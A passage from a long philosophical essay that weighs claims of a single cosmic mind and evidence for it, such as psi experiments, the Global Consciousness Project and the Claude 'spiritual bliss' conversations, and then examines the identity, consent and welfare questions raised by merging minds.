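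If Kastrup is right about all the patients, dissociation would explain why Ruth's experiences are private, but it casts doubt on the unity of the whole. If somebody still experiences all the dots together once there are no arrows between the clusters, Kastrup needs Miller's distinction to avoid a contradiction. If nobody does, the cosmic mind has broken into pieces that we would call one mind only out of habit.

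Kastrup would answer that the pieces are still one because they are patterns in the same medium. *Non-Constitutive Cosmopsychism* similarly distinguishes three components of a subject, including a substance that belongs to an undivided whole. Kastrup compares his medium to a quantum field, in which every particle is a vibration of the same field. But materialists already believe that Ruth's brain and Idris's brain are patterns in the same fields, and they don't conclude that there is only one brain. If unity means only sharing a medium, the One Mind is a theory of what minds are made of and does not reduce the number of minds.

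Kolak and Zuboff avoid the contradiction more easily, because they don't think that one subject must have all its experiences together, but they face a different worry. Qualia Computing's *Binding Quiddities* (2019) reproduces a passage in which Chalmers discusses the view that each of us is identical to a conscious universe. He says it seems to follow that we are all identical to one another and have the same experiences. Kolak and Zuboff accept the first part, and can accept the second if it means only that the one subject has both Ruth's experiences and Idris's in separate places. But then there are still two minds in the ordinary sense, with two sets of memories and two points of view, and counting one subject instead of two changes nothing that Ruth or Idris could notice.

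### A unity to discover and a unity to build

A global brain would begin to exist at some date, after people had built enough of it. The One Mind, if there is one, existed when people lived in caves, and the most anyone could do is discover it. (Teilhard is closer to the builders here, since he thought the union of minds still lay ahead.) Either claim can be true without the other:

| | People build a global mind | Nobody builds one |
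|---|---|---|
| **The One Mind is real** | Ruth and Idris exchange thoughts through the network, but they were already one | Ruth and Idris are one, and still have to telephone each other |
| **The One Mind is not real** | Ruth and Idris exchange thoughts, and are one only if the network itself makes them so | Ruth and Idris are two people with telephones |

In the top left case, the network adds communication but no new unity. Ruth and Idris were already one, but the network lets them finish a diagnosis faster. The top right case is the world as Dossey sees it. He believes mystics reached the One Mind thousands of years ago, so he doesn't think people have to wait for engineers.

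Heylighen and Schneider expect the bottom left case, or something near it. Their forecasts depend on computing power, commercial incentives and the way people use machines, and none of these would change if Dossey turned out to be wrong. Most people who have never heard of these ideas probably assume they live in the bottom right case.

So showing that either the One Mind or a working global brain exists would not make the other more likely. If the One Mind exists, all minds were already one centuries before electronic communication.

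The two claims can even conflict. If Kolak and Zuboff are right that there was never more than one subject, a merger can't turn two subjects into one, as some people hope it will. A link could at most bring together experiences that the one subject was already having separately.

### Where "connected" becomes "one consciousness"

The futurist Alex Vikoulov combines both claims in his Syntellect Hypothesis. He expects people and intelligent machines to merge into a single conscious superorganism, the Syntellect, through the internet, brain interfaces and eventually uploading. In *The Coming New Global Mind*, Vikoulov (2016) begins with Dossey's definition of the One Mind, then asks when the web might become self-aware.

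Vikoulov says that people are becoming ever more interconnected, and quotes a prediction by Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, that the internet will create a global neural network that we could call "the ONE". Vikoulov then describes it as "a living conscious entity, a single mind" of billions of people and machines. He gives no argument that the network has experiences or that they all belong to one subject, and neither claim follows from growing connection or from the name. To support them, he would need one of List's bridge principles and evidence that the internet satisfies it.

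Vikoulov gives other arguments for the same conclusion. In a later essay, he points out that all life on Earth descends from a single cell and infers that "Literally, we are all 'one.'" But descent from one thing doesn't make the descendants one thing. Two sisters have the same mother and can still disagree. He also draws on Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation, and concludes that we are one consciousness living through billions of lives. Even if we are simulated, one program can run many characters, so being in a single program wouldn't show that we are a single subject.

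Vikoulov is also unclear about when the unity begins. In one essay, he says that we are "currently birthing" the Syntellect, which suggests that it doesn't fully exist yet. In the essay on the global mind, he predicts a "singular planetary consciousness" but then asks, "Or are we already?", which suggests that it may already exist. He also promises that people who join the global mind will always perceive themselves as individuals. This brings back the decombination problem, because he has to explain how one mind could contain billions of people who each feel separate. Building the mind out of computers doesn't make that easier to explain.

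### Whether technology could remove a filter

One way to reconcile Vikoulov's claims is to suppose that everyone already belongs to one mind, that brains hide this from us, and that technology could remove the obstacle. "Becoming" one mind would then mean discovering that we always were one.

This reading requires the filter theory to be true, meaning that there is a single wider mind and the brain keeps people from experiencing it. The technology must also weaken the filter, which doesn't follow from the theory. An implant that sends Ruth a signal gives her brain one more thing to process, so on Huxley's account it adds to her ordinary experience without giving her access to the wider mind. He thought mescaline worked by interfering with the brain's normal activity, so a device that quietened parts of the brain would be a better candidate for weakening the filter than a fast connection,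 which keeps the brain busier.

Kastrup's version is no more helpful to engineers. In the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2019), he says that the boundary between a person and the rest of the cosmic mind appears to us as skin and sense organs. Phones and screens work through the sense organs, so they send messages across that boundary without removing it. A brain implant bypasses the eyes and ears, but if it united Ruth and Idris, the most likely result under his theory would be one larger alter, still cut off from everyone else.

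An experiment could in principle distinguish a removed filter from an ordinary link. If the link only carries signals, Ruth can learn from Idris only what he has seen, remembered or worked out. If it gives her access to a wider mind, she might also know things that neither of them had any means of learning, such as a random number that a machine had printed and sealed in an envelope. Without such a result, even a perfect link between their brains would not be evidence of a One Mind.

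## The evidence offered for a One Mind

Dossey thinks evidence for the One Mind already exists. He relies mainly on telepathy experiments, the reports of people who came close to death, experiences that twins seem to share at a distance, and the feeling of being one with everything. Critics usually ask whether these things happen as he describes them. But even if they all do, each would need something more to support a single mind:

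| Evidence | What it would show if it held up | What a One Mind would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Telepathy experiments | Information passes between people by an unknown route | A sign that sender and receiver are one subject, since two subjects can exchange messages |
| Near-death reports | People can be conscious while their brains barely work | A sign that they share this consciousness, since each could have a separate soul |
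| Twins' shared experiences | Some pairs feel the same thing at the same time | A sign that they have one experience and not two that match |
| Experiences of unity | People can lose the sense of being separate | A sign that the boundary itself has gone |

Such a sign is hard to identify. The best candidate is probably knowing the number in the sealed envelope, but someone who could simply see inside the envelope would know it too.

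### The case for telepathy

The best-known telepathy test uses the ganzfeld, German for "whole field". A receiver lies back under a red light with half a ping-pong ball over each eye and white noise playing through headphones. In another room, a sender looks at a picture or video clip that a computer has picked at random. The receiver spends 15 to 30 minutes describing whatever comes to mind, then usually tries to pick out what the sender saw from four options. Someone guessing at random would be right 25% of the time.

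Tressoldi and Storm (2024), in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, combined 113 results from experiments published between 1974 and 2020. They found an average effect size of about 0.08 and translated it into 6.8 percentage points above chance, which seems too high. In a test with four choices, an effect of 0.08 comes to 0.08 × √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 3.5 points, so receivers would be right 28 or 29 times in a hundred. The 6.8-point figure is a simple average that gives small, imprecise experiments as much weight as precise ones.

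An effect this small is very hard to detect. The average experiment had 43 trials. Tressoldi and Storm recommend at least 245, but if the smaller estimate of the effect is right, an experiment would need nearly a thousand trials to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

Small experiments that fail are also easy to leave unpublished. Tressoldi and Storm calculate that this could explain most of the effect only if significant results were at least four times as likely to be published as others. They doubt that it does, since parapsychology journals publish failures, but they concede that a moderate bias might be enough. They also cite a simulation from *Testing for Questionable Research Practices in a Meta-Analysis* (Bierman, Spottiswoode and Bijl, 2016), in which dubious practices such as stopping an experiment at a convenient moment could inflate the effect but did not account for all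 of it.

Some ganzfeld experiments have no sender, so nobody looks at the target. The average effect was 0.08 with a sender and 0.04 without one, but both figures are so uncertain that the difference may be due to chance. So even someone who accepts the results can't be confident that a second mind contributes anything.

*The Experimental Evidence for Parapsychological Phenomena* (Cardeña, 2018) made the broadest case for "psi", the usual name for telepathy, precognition and similar abilities. The review appeared in *American Psychologist*, the flagship journal of the American Psychological Association, and covered more than 750 studies, according to The Psychologist. Cardeña concluded that the evidence for psi is "comparable to that for established phenomena in psychology".

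The psychologists Arthur Reber and James Alcock replied that psi is impossible because it would violate basic principles of physics, such as the rule that causes come before their effects, an argument they summarise in *Why Parapsychological Claims Cannot Be True*. They did not examine the data, which they considered irrelevant. In their view, any data showing that pigs can fly must be flawed. Cardeña answered that ignoring data goes against a core tenet of science, and that eminent physicists have not considered psi incompatible with physics.

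Reber and Alcock are right that a claim in conflict with well-tested physics needs unusually strong evidence. But if they give psi a probability of zero, no experiment could change their minds. Cardeña's comparison also has a weakness, because many established phenomena in psychology have proved hard to replicate. In 2015 a large group of researchers repeated 100 psychology experiments and got significant results in little more than a third.

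### Tests with stricter rules

Daryl Bem's 2011 study of psi was one of the experiments that made psychologists doubt their methods. Bem, a psychologist, asked people to guess which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture. The computer chose the position only after they had guessed. When the picture was erotic, they were right 53.1% of the time, which Bem took as evidence of precognition.

Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues repeated this experiment for the Transparent Psi Project and reported the results in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (2023). A panel of 15 researchers who accepted Bem's interpretation and 14 who didn't agreed on the design. The team published its hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Software sent every response straight to a public archive, and outside auditors checked the work. Ten laboratories tested 2,115 people in 37,836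 trials with erotic pictures, and they were right 49.89% of the time. The Skeptic's *The Transparent Psi Project* (2023) quotes the team's estimate that this result is 72 times more likely if people were guessing at random than if they did better than chance.

The design could reliably detect a true success rate of 51% or more, but it would probably have missed one of 50.2%. The study tested precognition, so it doesn't refute the ganzfeld results, but it does make them harder to trust, because an earlier meta-analysis had made Bem's experiment look like one of the most robust in the field. Psi Encyclopedia's *Transparent Psi Project* reports that people still argue over whether the test was fair. But the believers on the panel had approved the conditions in advance.

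Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025) followed with a larger replication, reported in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*. They tested 26,483 people online in three studies, with success rates of 49.48%, 49.65% and 50.07%. The second result was significantly below chance, as if people foresaw the erotic pictures and avoided them. The third and largest study found no such effect. The researchers also ran the whole procedure with a random number generator making the guesses and found no bias in the equipment.

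The same pattern appears across the field. In *Study preregistration*, Wiseman and Watt (2026) compared psi studies on a public registry with others from the same journals. Researchers found support for 16% of the hypotheses they had preregistered and 46.6% of those they hadn't. Proponents can fairly point out that 16% is more than the roughly 5% expected by chance. But Wiseman and Watt warn that preregistration doesn't prevent other faults, such as poor randomisation. They also report that 13 of the 53 registered confirmatory studies had no results because they were unfinished or abandoned.

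Two recent tests bear more directly on Dossey's claims, and both had prominent defenders of psi among their researchers. In *Who is calling?*, Stedall and Tressoldi (2025) asked 117 people to say which of two callers was ringing before they answered. They were right in 294 of 604 trials, slightly less than half. In *Probing Top Performers in a Forced-Choice Clairvoyant Task*, Delorme, Radin and Wahbeh (2026) analysed more than 25 million attempts to guess a hidden target online, a task close to the sealed-envelope test. People scored at chance when they completed a run of the planned length. They scored above chance in very short runs that they ended early, but they may have stopped because they had just made a lucky guess.

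### Reports from the edge of death, and from twins

People who survive a cardiac arrest sometimes remember floating above their bodies and watching the doctors. In a 2023 study, Sam Parnia and his colleagues placed a tablet that displayed images near patients during resuscitation and played the names of fruits through headphones. Of the 28 survivors they interviewed, 11 reported memories or perceptions that suggested some awareness. None identified the image, and one identified the fruits. The sample was tiny because few people survive a cardiac arrest. Even a correct report of the image would have shown only that one patient could see without using their eyes, not that the patient shared a mind with anyone.

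Stories about twins usually describe one twin feeling dread or pain just as the other has an accident. Suppose a country has 100,000 pairs of twins, one twin in each pair has a serious accident every 20 years, and the other wakes with unexplained dread ten days a year. By luck alone, the dread and the accident will fall on the same day in

100,000 × 1/20 × 10/365 ≈ 137

pairs every year. Those families will remember it for life, while thousands of others will forget a bad morning on which nothing happened. Identical twins also have the same genes and often similar habits, so they may fall ill or make the same choices at about the same time without any contact.

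### Random machines and world events

The Global Consciousness Project looked for a collective mind in the output of electronic random number generators. The psychologist Roger Nelson and his colleagues began running a network of these machines in 1998, and *Effects of Mass Consciousness*, by Nelson and Bancel, describes it as covering 65 sites. Nelson's team predicted that the output would become slightly less random when a major event held many people's attention at once.

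Each generator adds up 200 random bits every second, like someone counting heads in 200 coin tosses. Global Consciousness Project's *Determining that the GCP is a goal-oriented effect* explains that Nelson and an informal group picked events that seemed engaging and global enough, and that Nelson then set the start and end times. They were supposed to do this before anyone looked at the data. The usual calculation then went as follows:

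1. Turn each generator's sum into a standard score by subtracting 100, the expected value, and dividing by the standard deviation, about 7.07.
2. For each second, add the scores of all the generators, divide by the square root of the number of generators, and square the result. These squares average 1 if the generators are independent, and more if they tend to drift in the same direction.
3. Add the squares for the whole event and convert the total into one score, which should average 0 with a standard deviation of 1 if nothing unusual is happening.
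4. Add the scores of all the events and divide by the square root of the number of events.

According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Peter A Bancel*, the project tested 500 events over 17 years, and the combined score was about 7.3. The odds against chance alone producing a score that high are about seven trillion to one.

The average effect was nevertheless tiny. If each event scores m on average, the combined score is 500m/√500, or m√500. Setting this equal to 7.3 gives m ≈ 0.33, a third of a standard deviation. About 63% of events would then score above zero, compared with 50% by chance. In an event that lasted six hours, the squares in the second step would average about 1.003 instead of 1. An effect this small can't be seen in any single event and appears only when researchers add up hundreds of them, which also adds up any small bias in how they chose the events.

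Peter Bancel, a physicist who worked on the project for many years, came to doubt that a global mind caused the result. In *Searching for Global Consciousness* (2017), he argues that the experimenters unconsciously used psi to choose events and times in which the random output happened to fluctuate in their favour. This explanation is still paranormal, but it requires only a few gifted people in the project and no collective mind.

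The two explanations predict different results. If mass attention affects the machines, the effect should survive when another researcher picks slightly different times, and it should appear during similar events that Nelson never selected. If the effect comes from the choice of events and times, it should be largely confined to the chosen periods. Bancel reports that all his tests favoured the second explanation. Nelson calls this conclusion premature and disputes Bancel's assumptions in *Weighting the Parameters, a Response to Bancel's "Searching for Global Consciousness"*. Supporters of a global mind have since reported patterns outside the selected events.

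Sceptics think that ordinary selection could produce the effect Bancel attributes to psi. If an experimenter saw the scores for two separate periods around each event and kept the higher one, the average score would rise from 0 to 1/√π, or about 0.56. Doing this for fewer than 300 of the 500 events would produce the whole effect. The team's rules were meant to prevent this, and nobody has shown that the team broke them that often. But when Edwin May and James Spottiswoode reanalysed the data from 11 September 2001, they concluded that a reported effect depended on the period the researchers had chosen. An independent group could settle much of the dispute by using a fixed rule, such as a count of news stories, to choose both the events and the times.

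Even a successful replication would not show that a One Mind exists. A stadium crowd can make the stands shake by jumping together without sharing a mind.

### What people feel when boundaries dissolve

Experiences of unity are much easier to produce than telepathy. In 2006 Roland Griffiths and his colleagues at Johns Hopkins University gave 36 volunteers a high dose of psilocybin, the active ingredient in magic mushrooms, and in a separate session methylphenidate, the stimulant sold as Ritalin. After each session, the volunteers filled in questionnaires about unity, sacredness, timelessness and the sense of having met an ultimate reality. By the researchers' criteria, 22 had a complete mystical experience after psilocybin and 4 did after methylphenidate. Two months later, about two-thirds ranked the psilocybin session among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives.

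All the volunteers already took part in religious or spiritual activities, which may have influenced what they reported, and psilocybin is hard to mistake for a stimulant. Still, there is little reason to doubt that they felt something profound.

Brain scans don't show whether people who feel part of a larger mind on psilocybin are right. In 2024, Joshua Siegel and his colleagues scanned seven people repeatedly and found that the drug disrupted the usual coordination between brain regions, especially in a network that is active when people think about themselves. Someone who believes the brain filters a larger mind would expect roughly this result if the drug had opened the filter, and a materialist would expect it if the brain had stopped keeping track of where the self ends.

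After an injection at the dentist, your lip can feel enormous even though a mirror shows that it isn't. Your sense of where you end can be wrong in the same way, so neither a feeling of unity nor the ordinary feeling of being separate proves whether people really are separate. People can also interpret the feeling of unity differently. Dossey takes it as contact with one great self, while many Buddhists would take the same experience as a sign that there is no self.

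A better test would, unlike the questionnaires, require an answer that researchers could check. Suppose Ruth takes psilocybin and feels certain that she and Idris are one. Researchers could show Idris a picture in another room and ask Ruth to pick it out from a set of four. This would be a ganzfeld experiment with a drug in place of the ping-pong balls.

### Two copies of Claude

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and behaviour, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Its researchers had let two copies of Opus 4 talk to each other, with little instruction except that they could discuss anything. In nearly all of the 200 conversations, each 30 turns long, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. Most conversations then turned to gratitude and cosmic unity, sometimes with Sanskrit, strings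 of emoji or nearly blank messages. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not deliberately trained the model to behave this way. The pattern also appeared in about 13% of separate tests in which the model had a specific task or role.

One explanation is that the models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including mystical texts and stories about machines becoming conscious. Another is that Anthropic trains Claude to be warm, curious and open-minded, so two copies tend to agree with each other and intensify the tone with each reply. The blogger Scott Alexander compared this with asking an image generator to copy its own picture repeatedly, which turns a slight bias into a caricature. If each reply made a theme just 10% stronger, it would be about 17 times as strong after 30 replies. The two explanations are compatible, and nobody has established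 how much each contributes.

The conversations between the two copies can be explained without assuming that either copy discovered anything about minds. Both copies have the same training, so their agreement adds very little to what one copy would have written alone. They exchange only text, which the researchers can read in full, so the conversations don't show a hidden link between them. The conversations would also look the same whether or not either copy felt anything.

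## Who survives a merger, and whether it is worth wanting

If people aren't all one mind already, anyone who merges with another person has a separate life to lose. Sotala and Valpola give the example of Albert and Bob, whose minds join to form a single mind called Albob. Suppose both men already exist as software on one computer. Albob remembers both Albert's wedding and Bob's, and may well feel like both men. Sotala and Valpola leave open whether Albert and Bob died in the merger, and whether forcing them into it would have been murder.

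Even if Albob is a single subject with a single stream of experience, we don't know who he is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* calls this the persistence question, which asks what it takes for someone who exists at one time to exist at another. It is easy to confuse with the question of how much someone has changed. A man who says that prison made him a different person still exists, and Albert wants to know whether he will still exist after the merger.

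### Whether Albert and Bob are still alive

Albob can't literally be both men. If Albert is Albob and Bob is Albob, then Albert is Bob, but they were two people. So at most one of them has become Albob, and there is no reason to pick either.

On a bodily view, a person lasts as long as their living body does. Albert and Bob fail this test before they merge, because neither took his body into the computer. Ruth and Idris, the imaginary radiologists, would both survive even a full merger through their implants, because both bodies would still be alive, even if a single mind controlled them. That is hard to accept. Madden, in *Personal Identity and the Self*, discusses similar problems with conjoined twins and split-brain patients, where the number of minds may not match the number of bodies.

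According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who have written about the question since the early twentieth century prefer some form of psychological continuity. On this view, a later person is Albert if that person inherits Albert's memories, beliefs and preferences in the right way. Albob inherits them from both men, so the simplest form of the theory leads back to the contradiction. Some defenders add a uniqueness condition. In the version Sotala and Valpola describe, Albert can be Albob only if nobody else is continuous with Albob. Because Bob is also continuous with Albob, neither man survives and Albob is a new person.

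This condition has an odd consequence for people who want to merge with AI. Suppose Albert merges with an AI system that isn't a person but contributes exactly what Bob would have contributed. The resulting mind is the same in every detail as the one a merger with Bob would have produced, but Albert has no rival, so he survives. It is hard to believe that his life could depend on whether his partner counted as a person. In the Nautilus essay *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?*, Schneider warns that "The cost of brain enhancement may be your identity." One would expect any loss of identity to depend on how much of Albert's mind the merger changed.

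The philosopher David Lewis thought of a person as spread out over time, so two people could share part of their lives. On this view, Albert and Bob would both survive, and from the merger on they would have every thought in common. This avoids the contradiction, but it means Albob's one mind belongs to two people and neither can notice the other.

### What Parfit thought fusion preserves

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought people cared too much about whether they would strictly be the same person. In *Personal identity* (1971), he argued that identity is all-or-nothing only in its logic and is by nature a matter of degree. What matters in survival, he held, is the degree to which a later person is connected to an earlier one.

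Parfit's example of fusion in *Personal Identity* is more physical than Albob. Two people fall unconscious, their bodies grow into one, and one person wakes up. This person can have what he calls q-memories of both lives. A q-memory is a belief that seems like a memory and depends on an experience somebody really had, in the way memories normally do. It differs from an ordinary memory only in that the experience may have been another person's.

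When two people fuse, the new person can keep all their memories but only some of their character. If one loves the architect Palladio and plans to visit Venice, and the other loves the painter Giotto and plans to visit Padua, the new person can have both tastes and make both trips. If one always votes Labour and the other Conservative, Parfit expects the new person to be a floating voter. He denies that this clearly amounts to death, since many people would welcome a treatment that changed some of their desires. People could also choose a partner for fusion as carefully as they would a spouse, perhaps after a "trial fusion". He concludes that fusion is neither clearly survival nor clearly a failure to survive.

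A thought experiment supports him. Suppose Albob will be in terrible pain the morning after the merger unless someone pays a large sum beforehand. Albert and Bob would surely each have a selfish reason to pay, even if both accept that neither of them will strictly be Albob.

Parfit makes fusion sound gentler than it might be. Losing a strong dislike of red hair, another of his examples, matters little. But if a pacifist fuses with an enthusiastic soldier and their convictions cancel out, the resulting person won't much care about war, an outcome both of them would probably have hated. The problem gets worse as more people merge. If Albert merges with 99 others, all his memories may survive, but they will be about 1% of what the new mind remembers, and his wishes will have so little effect on what it wants that it could do almost nothing he would have done.

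### Sudden and gradual mergers

The speed of a merger affects survival on some theories but not on others. Zohny and Savulescu use Parfit's distinction between connectedness and continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention, while continuity needs only overlapping chains of such links. You may remember nothing from the age of three, but you are continuous with that child through the days in between. They argue that a sudden merger could break so many direct links that an existing psychological identity would die and a new one would replace it. If the merger took years, both identities might persist.

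The speed of the merger makes no difference on the bodily view. Merging slowly doesn't satisfy the uniqueness condition either, because Bob is Albert's rival whether they merge overnight or over 20 years. A slow merger only makes it harder to say when the two men disappeared.

If continuity is enough for survival, whether Albert survives could depend on how fast the merger happens. Parfit later suggested that a person needs at least half the usual number of direct connections from one day to the next. A slow merger could easily meet that standard every day, while a sudden one might fail it.

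But Parfit thought direct connections probably mattered more than chains of them, and by that measure a slow merger could be worse than a sudden one. If a slow merger removes a tenth of Albert's remaining connections each year, he has about 12% of the original ones left after 20 years (0.9^20). A sudden fusion that kept every memory might leave him more closely connected to Albob. Ordinary ageing also breaks connections, but it doesn't replace them with Bob's.

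### The case for a hivemind society

Someone might want to merge even if they would not survive. Danaher and Petersen imagine that a collective like the Borg visits Earth, but politely offers each person a choice. They defend the possibility that joining would be desirable. Their opening argument, which they call the argument from axiological openness (openness about values), aims only to get the idea a fair hearing:

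1. If moral norms vary and change dramatically, we should be open to the possibility that ours are wrong, and to experimenting with others.
2. Moral norms do vary and change dramatically.
3. The Western commitment to the individual is one of our present norms.
4. So we should be open to alternatives, including a hivemind.

In support of the second premise, they point out that a white man in Europe in the late 1700s would probably have endorsed slavery and legal torture and denied women equal rights. But people overturned those norms largely by insisting that every individual counts, so this history may be a reason to take individuals more seriously. Considering an idea is also much easier than trying it, especially if the experiment can't be undone.

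Danaher and Petersen then argue that a hivemind could be good. They don't claim that it would preserve everything people value, since every way of life involves trade-offs. It need only serve some important goods and make up for significant losses. They name four:

- Intimacy is part of a good life. Separate minds prevent people from being completely intimate, and shared experience would remove that barrier.
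- Solving problems and achieving goals are also part of a good life. Hard problems increasingly need groups in which nobody understands the whole, so closer union would let people achieve more.
- Morality asks people to be impartial. Belief in a separate self encourages people to favour themselves, so giving it up would make them more altruistic.
- A meaningful life requires satisfaction, valuable results or both, and a group could have them too. Some philosophers also find meaning in joining something larger, and a collective might live much longer than any member.

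Whether merging would help people achieve more depends on the problem, because people who merge lose the independent judgements that help a group catch mistakes. The claim that merging would make people more impartial seems confused. If Ruth and Idris became one person, and that person gave one body's lunch to the other, nobody would call it generous. A hivemind could also be completely selfish towards outsiders. Parfit did feel less trapped in himself when he stopped believing in a deep self, and wrote that "the walls of my glass tunnel disappeared", but he got there through philosophy, without merging with anyone. A merged mind could outlast the people who formed it without extending their lives, just as companies often outlive their founders.

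### Objections to the hivemind

Danaher and Petersen answer the objection that people can't give up individualism. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that the human body is the basic kind of agent, because each of us has to act with one body and so has to settle conflicting motives into one plan. Tim Christie adds that humans are biologically separate organisms and that our moral practices have to fit this fact. Danaher and Petersen reply that human culture already works somewhat like a hive, that technology might remove the need for one mind per body, and that a hivemind could itself be a larger individual. Their reply is reasonable, since Korsgaard and Christie both accept that their arguments depend on present technology.

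Danaher and Petersen also mention the philosopher Galen Strawson, who says he has no strong sense of being the same self over time. This reply is less convincing, because someone can feel cut off from the person he was last year and still never confuse himself with someone else.

Another objection is that communist and nationalist regimes put the group before the individual, millions of people suffered, and we shouldn't try it again. Danaher and Petersen answer that these regimes weren't trying to create a group mind, and that any attempt at such unity may have failed because the technology didn't exist. They also say that joining should be voluntary. Only this last point offers much protection against similar suffering. Much of that suffering happened because a few people could decide whom the group would sacrifice, and a better brain link wouldn't necessarily take that power away.

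The philosopher Sven Nyholm debated the question with Danaher in *Should We Use Technology to Merge Minds?* (2021). He mostly set aside doubts about the technology and focused on concepts and values. He drew on Ronald Dworkin, who held that our values form a connected whole and that we understand each one through the others. If Dworkin was right, we can't remove individualism and expect intimacy, achievement and meaning to stay the same. Friendship, for example, consists partly of what one person owes another, so it isn't clear what would be left of it without another person.

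Nyholm also cited an individualist theory of meaning by Jesper Ahlin Marceta. If meaning belongs to individual lives, a group can't simply take it over from its members. This argument is a serious challenge to Danaher and Petersen, because they recommend the hivemind by appealing to goods that people learned to value as separate individuals.

### When two people in love merge completely

Intimacy is a good test of this challenge because a merger seems more likely to increase it than any other value. In Plato's *Symposium*, Aristophanes imagines the god Hephaestus offering to weld two lovers into one, and says that no lover would refuse. Aristotle remarked in the *Politics* that one or both of them would perish if they merged.

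Suppose Marta and Jonas, the imaginary couple with the AI assistants, accept the offer to merge. Before the merger, Jonas could tell Marta about a humiliation he had never mentioned to anyone, and she could be kind about it. The person who exists afterwards knows about the humiliation without Jonas ever having confided in Marta, and has no partner to be kind about it.

Danaher and Petersen anticipate this worry and say that partners in a looser hivemind could keep some sense of being separate people, which seems right. If Marta could feel some of Jonas's grief and still comfort him, they might well be closer than any couple is today. Even then, they would probably want some privacy, because part of being close to someone is choosing to tell them things.

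Danaher and Petersen reply that people who seek intimacy are already trying to dissolve the boundaries between them, and that nothing in the "inner logic of intimacy" requires them to stop short of a complete merger. But a good thing can increase as we approach a limit and disappear when we reach it. For example, a translation may improve as it gets closer to the original, but a word-for-word copy of the original isn't a translation.

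So full merger would end the couple's intimacy. The person who remained might be happy, or might miss the company Marta and Jonas gave each other. Their daughter would have one parent with two bodies. Sotala and Valpola speculate that lovers might merge to express their loyalty. That could be a sincere expression of love, but it would end their relationship.

### Consent from someone who may not be there afterwards

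Danaher and Petersen answer one remaining objection, that consent makes no sense here. In one version, consent matters only to individualists, so it is irrelevant to anyone who accepts the hivemind. They reply that most of us still live in an individualist world and should follow its rules at least until the transition is well advanced. In another version, agreeing to dissolve is like agreeing to become a slave, which nobody can validly do. They reply that slaves lose their freedom but keep their sense of self, whereas a person who dissolves has no separate self left to be unfree. They think euthanasia is a closer comparison, and that anyone who accepts voluntary euthanasia should accept that people can choose to merge.

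But unlike euthanasia, the merger leaves someone, Albob, who has to live with the result. If Albert doesn't survive, he is helping to create a new person, which makes him more like a parent than a patient. Parents can't ask a child for permission to be born, but we expect them to think about the life the child will have. Albert's consent for himself doesn't settle whether Albob's life will be good.

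Even if Albert would survive the merger, he may not know what he is agreeing to. *Should We Use Technology to Merge Minds?* suggests in a note that fusion may be what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience, one we can't rationally evaluate until we have had it. In Paul's best-known example, your friends have become vampires and all recommend it, but they might do so only because they are now vampires. Albob's satisfaction would be weak evidence for the same reason. Zohny and Savulescu add that if a merger changes what someone counts as good, it is unclear how that person could rationally choose it by their current standards.

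Danaher and Petersen suggest trying a moderate merger before an irreversible one. That would help people decide whether they liked sharing sensations or memories, but it would be a poor guide to full fusion. Even a temporary full fusion might not help much. If Albert and Bob separated and neither could access the joint mind's memories, neither would know what the fusion had been like.

### Advance directives and the right to leave

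An advance directive is a document in which someone says what should happen to them if they become unable to decide. Zohny and Savulescu suggest that people could use one to limit a merger, for instance by asking doctors to disconnect them if their core values changed. They admit that this may not work, and compare it to the case of a Parkinson's patient who agrees to deep brain stimulation on condition that it preserves her personality. Her tremors improve, but she becomes more impulsive and takes up new interests. When doctors offer an adjustment that might reverse the change, she refuses because she likes who she has become.

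Suppose Albert leaves instructions to end the merger if he loses his religious faith, and Albob, who has no faith, wants to stay as he is. If Albob is Albert, he has changed his mind, which a competent adult can usually do. If he isn't Albert, Albert has left instructions to end somebody else's existence. The directive has little authority either way, though on Parfit's view it might have some, in proportion to how much of Albert remains. Bob may also have left the opposite directive.

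A right to leave works better while there are still two people. If one partner wants to stay merged and the other wants a "divorce", Zohny and Savulescu see no reason to force anyone to keep sharing their experiences, although they would weigh both partners' interests, as doctors do with conjoined twins who disagree. After a complete merger, neither partner remains to use the right. Albob could choose to split, but he might be choosing his own death, and it would be odd to call that Albert using his right to leave.

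Gradual mergers have a practical advantage because someone could switch off the link at each stage and ask the two people separately whether they wanted to continue. This would stop either partner from influencing the other's answers through the link at that moment, but it wouldn't protect them from slow changes in what they valued. Albert might sincerely agree every year for 20 years and end up as someone he would, at the start, have refused to become. Danaher and Petersen accept that small steps, each justified by the values people already have, could lead somewhere radically different.

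### How many people to count

Governments would have to decide how many people a merged mind was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the question of how many people exist at any one time the population question. Counting living human bodies is the obvious method, but it might give the wrong number, because some philosophers think that one body can contain two people, and after a merger two bodies could contain one. Sotala and Valpola also raise the legal questions of whether Albob, a merger of Albert and Bob, has to honour contracts that either of them signed, and who is bound if Albob signs one and then splits.

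The count could decide whether a merger made the world better. Suppose Ruth and Idris each have a welfare of 6 on some scale, and the single person they become has a welfare of 8:

| Way of counting | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare, one person per mind | 12 | 8 |
| Total welfare, one person per body | 12 | 16 |
| Average welfare per mind | 6 | 8 |

Counting bodies gives the highest total, but it counts the same happiness twice. If one mind enjoys a piece of music through two pairs of ears, only one person is enjoying it. Counting minds seems more accurate, and total welfare then rises only if the merged person's welfare is above 12. Someone who cares about average welfare would approve of the merger even if the total did not rise.

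If two people merged into one mind, both of their bodies would still need food and medical care. Zohny and Savulescu ask which body should take an antidepressant if the merged mind is depressed, and whether a merged couple could sacrifice one body by leaving it unused and giving any medicine only to it. A health service might therefore have to plan for two bodies while asking one person for consent.

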